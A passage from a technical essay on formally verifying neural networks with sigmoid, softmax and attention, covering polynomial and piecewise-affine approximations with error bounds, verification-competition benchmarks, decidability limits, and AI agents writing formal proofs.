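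Their main result is a universal approximation theorem. Given any continuous function on a closed interval and any tolerance, it constructs a network with one hidden layer that approximates the function to within that tolerance. The activation function only has to be bounded and have limits 0 and 1, so the theorem also covers hard sigmoid and even the binary step function. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but verifying a trained network requires facts about that network's weights.

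Exact definitions can also justify changes to an algorithm. George and colleagues define attention in Lean as

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V,

where Q, K and V are matrices computed from the input, d is the length of the vectors being compared, and M is a mask that blocks certain positions, such as later words. FlashAttention, a popular way to compute this with less memory, processes the scores in blocks. It keeps a running maximum m and a running sum of the terms eᵛ⁻ᵐ. When a later block has a larger maximum m′, it multiplies the old sum by eᵐ⁻ᵐ′. This is correct because eᵛ⁻ᵐ · eᵐ⁻ᵐ′ = eᵛ⁻ᵐ′. George and colleagues have equality theorems relating block-by-block computation to the definition, and these need no numerical bound on the exponential. The GPU code that runs FlashAttention remains outside the proof.

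### Bounding the exponential with numbers

Proving an output-range property requires numerical bounds on σ. Because σ is increasing, a pre-activation between l and u gives an output between σ(l) and σ(u). For ReLU, the corresponding endpoints can be computed exactly, but σ(l) and σ(u) are usually irrational, so a proof needs a rational lower bound on σ(l) and a rational upper bound on σ(u).

Evaluating σ(l) in ordinary floating-point arithmetic doesn't provide such a fraction, because the rounded result may be slightly too high. George and colleagues confirmed in stress tests that evaluating the endpoints does not reliably enclose exponentials and similar functions. TorchLean can instead call Arb, a numerical library that returns a value with a guaranteed error radius. Arb runs outside Lean, so the kernel does not check its results and Arb becomes part of the trusted base.

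A proof assistant can also derive such bounds itself. To prove σ(3) > 0.95, it is enough to show that e³ > 19. The series 1 + 3 + 3²/2! + 3³/3! + … for e³ has only positive terms, so every partial sum is a rational lower bound, and the first seven terms add up to 19.4125. Isabelle has a procedure that proves such inequalities, and Brucker and Stell wrap it in a proof method that tries precision settings of 15, 30, 60 and 120 until one succeeds.

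Good bounds on the exponential are not enough for softmax, because its outputs must also sum to 1. The i-th output rises with the i-th score and falls as the others rise, so its extreme values are easy to find. With three scores between −1 and 1, each output lies between 1/(1 + 2e²) ≈ 0.063 and 1/(1 + 2e⁻²) ≈ 0.787. Each interval is as narrow as possible, but together they allow a sum of 2.36. Attention then uses the outputs as weights, multiplying them by other quantities that depend on the same input, which loosens the bounds further.

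### Replacing the exponential with a polynomial

Brucker and Stell also define substitutes for curved functions. They cut off the series for the exponential after degree n,

exptaylor n x = 1 + x + x²/2! + … + xⁿ/n!,

and use the result in place of eˣ. Sigmoid becomes sigmoidtaylor n v = 1/(1 + exptaylor n (−v)), and softmax, SiLU and several other functions get similar versions. With a fixed input and rational weights, Isabelle can then evaluate a network using only fractions. But TensorFlow has no counterpart to these functions, so a network trained with the ordinary sigmoid computes something else.

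The difference can be large. At v = 3 and degree 2, the polynomial is 1 − 3 + 4.5 = 2.5 and the substitute is 1/3.5 ≈ 0.286, while σ(3) ≈ 0.953. Raising the degree does not always help:

| Degree | Value of the substitute at 3 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.286 |
| 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.421 |
| 5 | 2.857 |
| 6 | 0.734 |
| 8 | 0.916 |
| 10 | 0.949 |
| exact sigmoid | 0.953 |

The degree-2 substitute reaches its maximum of 2/3 at v = 1 and falls towards 0 for larger inputs. If the small network from the first section used sigmoids instead of ReLUs, it would compute y = σ(x₁ + x₂) + σ(x₁ − x₂). With the substitute in place of σ, y is at most 4/3, so Isabelle would accept a proof that y ≤ 1.4. The claim is false for the real sigmoid, because y ≈ 1.462 at (1, 0).

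The substitute for softmax can reverse a decision. For the scores −4 and 0, softmax gives the weights 0.018 and 0.982. The degree-2 polynomial equals 5 at −4 and 1 at 0, so the weights become 0.833 and 0.167, and the wrong class gets the higher weight. Adding 4 to both scores does not change the true softmax, but the substitute then gives 0.071 and 0.929, which favors the right class. Many programs subtract the largest score before computing softmax to prevent overflow, which makes every score zero or negative, where this polynomial is least reliable.

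To carry a proof over to the original function, one needs a bound on the error. Brucker and Stell's chapter on activation functions contains no such lemma, but for even degrees the proof is short. Write A for e⁻ᵛ and B for its polynomial substitute. The error is

|1/(1 + A) − 1/(1 + B)| = |A − B| / ((1 + A)(1 + B)).

B is always positive when n is even. Its derivative is B without the last term, xⁿ/n!, and is 0 at B's lowest point, so B equals xⁿ/n! there, which is positive. If v ≥ 0, Taylor's theorem gives |A − B| ≤ vⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)!, and the denominator is greater than 1. If v < 0, the bound is larger by a factor of e⁻ᵛ, but 1 + A is larger than that factor and cancels it. In both cases the error is at most |v|ⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)!.

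At v = 3 and degree 10, the bound is 0.0044, and the true error is about 0.0032. At degree 2, the bound guarantees an error below 0.01 only when |v| is less than about 0.39. For pre-activations between −8 and 8, it takes degree 24 to guarantee an error below 0.012. Designers can avoid the need for an error bound by training and running the network with the polynomial itself.

### Straight pieces with a proved error

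A PWA approximation reaches the same accuracy with simpler formulas. It divides the input range into intervals and replaces the curve on each with a chord, the straight line that joins the curve's values at the two endpoints.

Let f be twice continuously differentiable on [a, b], let p be its chord, and fix a point x strictly between a and b. Choose the number K that makes

g(t) = f(t) − p(t) − K(t − a)(t − b)

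equal to 0 at t = x. Then g is 0 at a, x and b. Between two zeros of a differentiable function, its derivative has a zero, so g′ has at least two zeros and g″ has at least one. At that point, which we can call ξ, f″(ξ) = 2K, because the chord has no second derivative to contribute. Therefore

f(x) − p(x) = ½ f″(ξ)(x − a)(x − b).

The product (x − a)(x − b) is largest in size at the midpoint, where it is (b − a)²/4. The error is therefore at most

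(b − a)²/8 · max|f″|.

For the sigmoid, |σ″| is largest where σ = 1/2 ± √3/6, and its value there is √3/18 ≈ 0.0962. On intervals of width 1 the error is at most 0.0121. This is close to the truth: halfway between 1 and 2 the chord is too low by 0.0116. Other functions need narrower intervals for the same accuracy:

| Function | Largest size of f″ | Error bound, width 1 | Error bound, width 1/4 |
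|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid | 0.096 | 0.012 | 0.0008 |
| SiLU | 0.500 | 0.063 | 0.0039 |
| tanh | 0.770 | 0.096 | 0.0060 |
| GELU, exact formula | 0.798 | 0.100 | 0.0062 |

Sixteen chords cover the sigmoid from −8 to 8. Two constant pieces, σ(−8) and σ(8), cover the rest with an error below e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0003. Neighbouring pieces have the same value where they meet, so univalence holds by construction and the 18 pieces fit into the Coq record. A linear solver would need these endpoint values as fractions. Rounding them to four decimals adds at most 0.00005 to the error, and neighbouring pieces still agree if they use the same rounded value.

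The universal approximation theorem gives another construction of this kind, which approximates σ by a sum of hard sigmoids. Bryant and colleagues' recipe needs about 3,300 neurons to achieve an error of 0.012 on [−8, 8]. The recipe has to work for every continuous function, so it cannot rely on a second derivative as the chord bound does.

For the small network with sigmoids, the chord approximation is accurate enough to prove y ≤ 1.5. Raising x₁ raises both pre-activations, so y is largest at x₁ = 1, where both pre-activations lie between 0 and 2. The chord approximation of y is at most 2σ(1) ≈ 1.462 there. Each chord is too low by at most 0.0121, so the true y is at most 1.487. Interval bounds alone give only y ≤ 2σ(2) ≈ 1.762. Halving the chord width to 1/2 cuts the error by a factor of four, which gives y ≤ 1.469.

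The approach extends to SwiGLU and attention, because a product is a difference of squares:

uv = ((u + v)² − (u − v)²)/4.

Both u + v and u − v are affine, so a PWA approximation of the square is enough to approximate the product uv. With chords of width 1, the error in the product is at most 1/16.

This accuracy requires more pieces. An 18-piece approximation of the sigmoid has 17 boundary points and takes 17 ReLUs to write. In the Coq representation, ten such neurons give a list of 18¹⁰ entries, about 3.6 trillion, compared with 1,024 for ten ReLUs. Good bounds on a neuron's pre-activation can reduce the number of pieces needed. For example, a neuron whose pre-activation stays between 0.2 and 1.7 needs only two of the 18. Approximation errors from early layers also pass through the later weights, so a deep network may need much narrower intervals near its input.

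### What the verification contest covers

The annual contest shows what automatic verifiers attempt in practice. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists the functions used in its 25 benchmarks. Most use ReLU, and eight use curved functions, products or vision transformers, which apply attention to images. GELU, SiLU and SwiGLU do not appear in the list. Ladner and colleagues repeat the list for 2026 but do not give the activation functions for that year's five additional benchmarks.

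The table shows seven of the eight. It leaves out Yolo, a small object detector with a sigmoid, because its listed input size does not match its description.

| Benchmark | What makes it curved | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | softmax in attention | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| cGAN | some vision transformers | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| LinearizeNN | vision transformer | 203,000 | 4 |
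| NN4Sys | sigmoid | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 |
| Dist Shift | sigmoid | 342,000–855,000 | 792 |
| ml4acopf | sigmoid, sine and cosine | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 |
| Collins Aerospace | squares | 1.8 million | 1.2 million |

The ViT benchmark tests image transformers most directly. The α,β-CROWN team designed it and cut the models down to two or three layers with three attention heads each. They also replaced layer normalization, which divides by a quantity computed from the current input, with batch normalization, which uses stored constants after training and is therefore affine. The models classify about 60% of small colour images correctly. For each question, a verifier has 100 seconds to determine whether the class stays the same when every pixel value can change by up to 1/255.

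Llama 3's largest model has about five million times as many parameters as the larger of these two transformers. The cGAN networks are bigger, with up to 68 million parameters, but the verification questions about them vary only five inputs, and it is unclear from the contest reports whether the largest is a transformer. Even if it is, Llama 3's largest model is about 6,000 times larger. The developers of the verifier NeuralSAT are working on ZonoGPT, a method meant for large GPT models.

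The contest covers language indirectly, through a benchmark called safeNLP. A language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons sorts these lists into two classes. One of the benchmark's two tasks is to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The designers rephrase a sentence in many ways and draw the smallest box around the resulting lists. The verifier must then prove that the network assigns every point in the box to the right class. The proof covers only the ReLU network. A new rephrasing may fall outside the box, and deciding whether it does would require reasoning about the language model.

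α,β-CROWN and PyRAT accept transformers and curved activation functions, and α,β-CROWN can also split cases on these functions. Bright currently supports only ReLU. None of these tools has a machine-checked proof of its bounds for a whole transformer.

### Is the missing coverage only a matter of labour?

Proof assistants lag behind current architectures, arguably only because nobody has written the necessary lemmas. Much of the evidence supports this explanation. The sigmoid is decades older than proof assistants' neural-network libraries, yet Bryant and colleagues say that nobody had comprehensively formalized it before. The chord bound takes a few lines of calculus. In TorchLean, a new operator needs an exact definition, a rule for tensor shapes, derivative and bounding rules, a model of its rounding and a certificate checker. All of this is ordinary work that later users can reuse.

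A solver can split a ReLU into two affine phases that need no further approximation, but halving a sigmoid's input interval leaves a curve on each half. The approximation error falls by a factor of four with each halving but never reaches 0, so a solver that only splits and bounds can run forever on a claim that holds with no margin.

The small network with sigmoids has such a claim, y ≤ 2σ(1), which holds with equality at (1, 0). A proof that adds the error bound afterwards can't establish it with any chord width, but the sigmoid's shape can be used to prove it. Raising x₁ to 1 can only increase y, and it puts both pre-activations between 0 and 2, with an average of 1. The sigmoid is concave on that interval, so the average of its two values is at most σ(1), which gives the bound. This proof took insight into one network, and solvers have no general method for finding others like it.

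There may be no algorithm that can verify every network with smooth activation functions. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* proves that verification with a particular set of these functions is decidable if and only if the answer to a question posed by the logician Alfred Tarski is yes. Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and the exponential. The question was open when the paper appeared in 2023. PWA approximations avoid it if a small tolerance is acceptable, but they require more pieces.

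Floating-point arithmetic makes activation functions that use exponentials, such as softmax, even harder to verify. ReLU introduces no rounding error, and the IEEE standard fixes the result of every addition and multiplication. The standard recommends correct rounding for the exponential but does not require it, so two libraries can return different last digits for the same input. TorchLean's theorem linking its bit-level model to rounded real arithmetic covers square roots and maxima but not exponentials. Extending the theorem to deployed softmax requires proving or assuming an error bound for the particular library's exponential.

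### What AI-written proofs make cheaper

AI agents have sharply reduced the effort of writing formal proofs. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose published proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, finished it in 24 days, and the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The missing lemmas about GELU, SwiGLU and layer normalization are a much smaller job, as are the block-matrix proofs that took up so much of the Coq development. If proof-writing were the only obstacle, libraries could catch up with current architectures in weeks.

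AI also makes verifiers easier to build. Vibecheck, the AI-written tool that came second in the 2026 contest, took its developers two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Nobody has proved Vibecheck correct, but an agent that can write such a tool could plausibly also write certificates for its answers and a proof that the checker is sound.

A proof that bounds are sound applies to every network, but a computer still has to calculate the bounds for each one, and they may be too loose to prove the property. If the property then requires billions of case splits, the computer has to check them all, whoever wrote the checker. An agent might find a shorter argument, as in the example y ≤ 2σ(1), but that example has two neurons and symmetric weights, and a trained network may have no comparable structure. The complexity results from the first section suggest that some true properties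 have no short proof.

Even with agents, the definitions still need checking, and the kernel cannot check them. Mathematicians agreed on the statement of the classification decades ago, but a theorem about a language model has to include its weights, its tokenizer and the exact behaviour of its softmax, any of which can change with a new version. Agents can help by comparing the definitions with the running software on many inputs, including inputs chosen to expose a mismatch.
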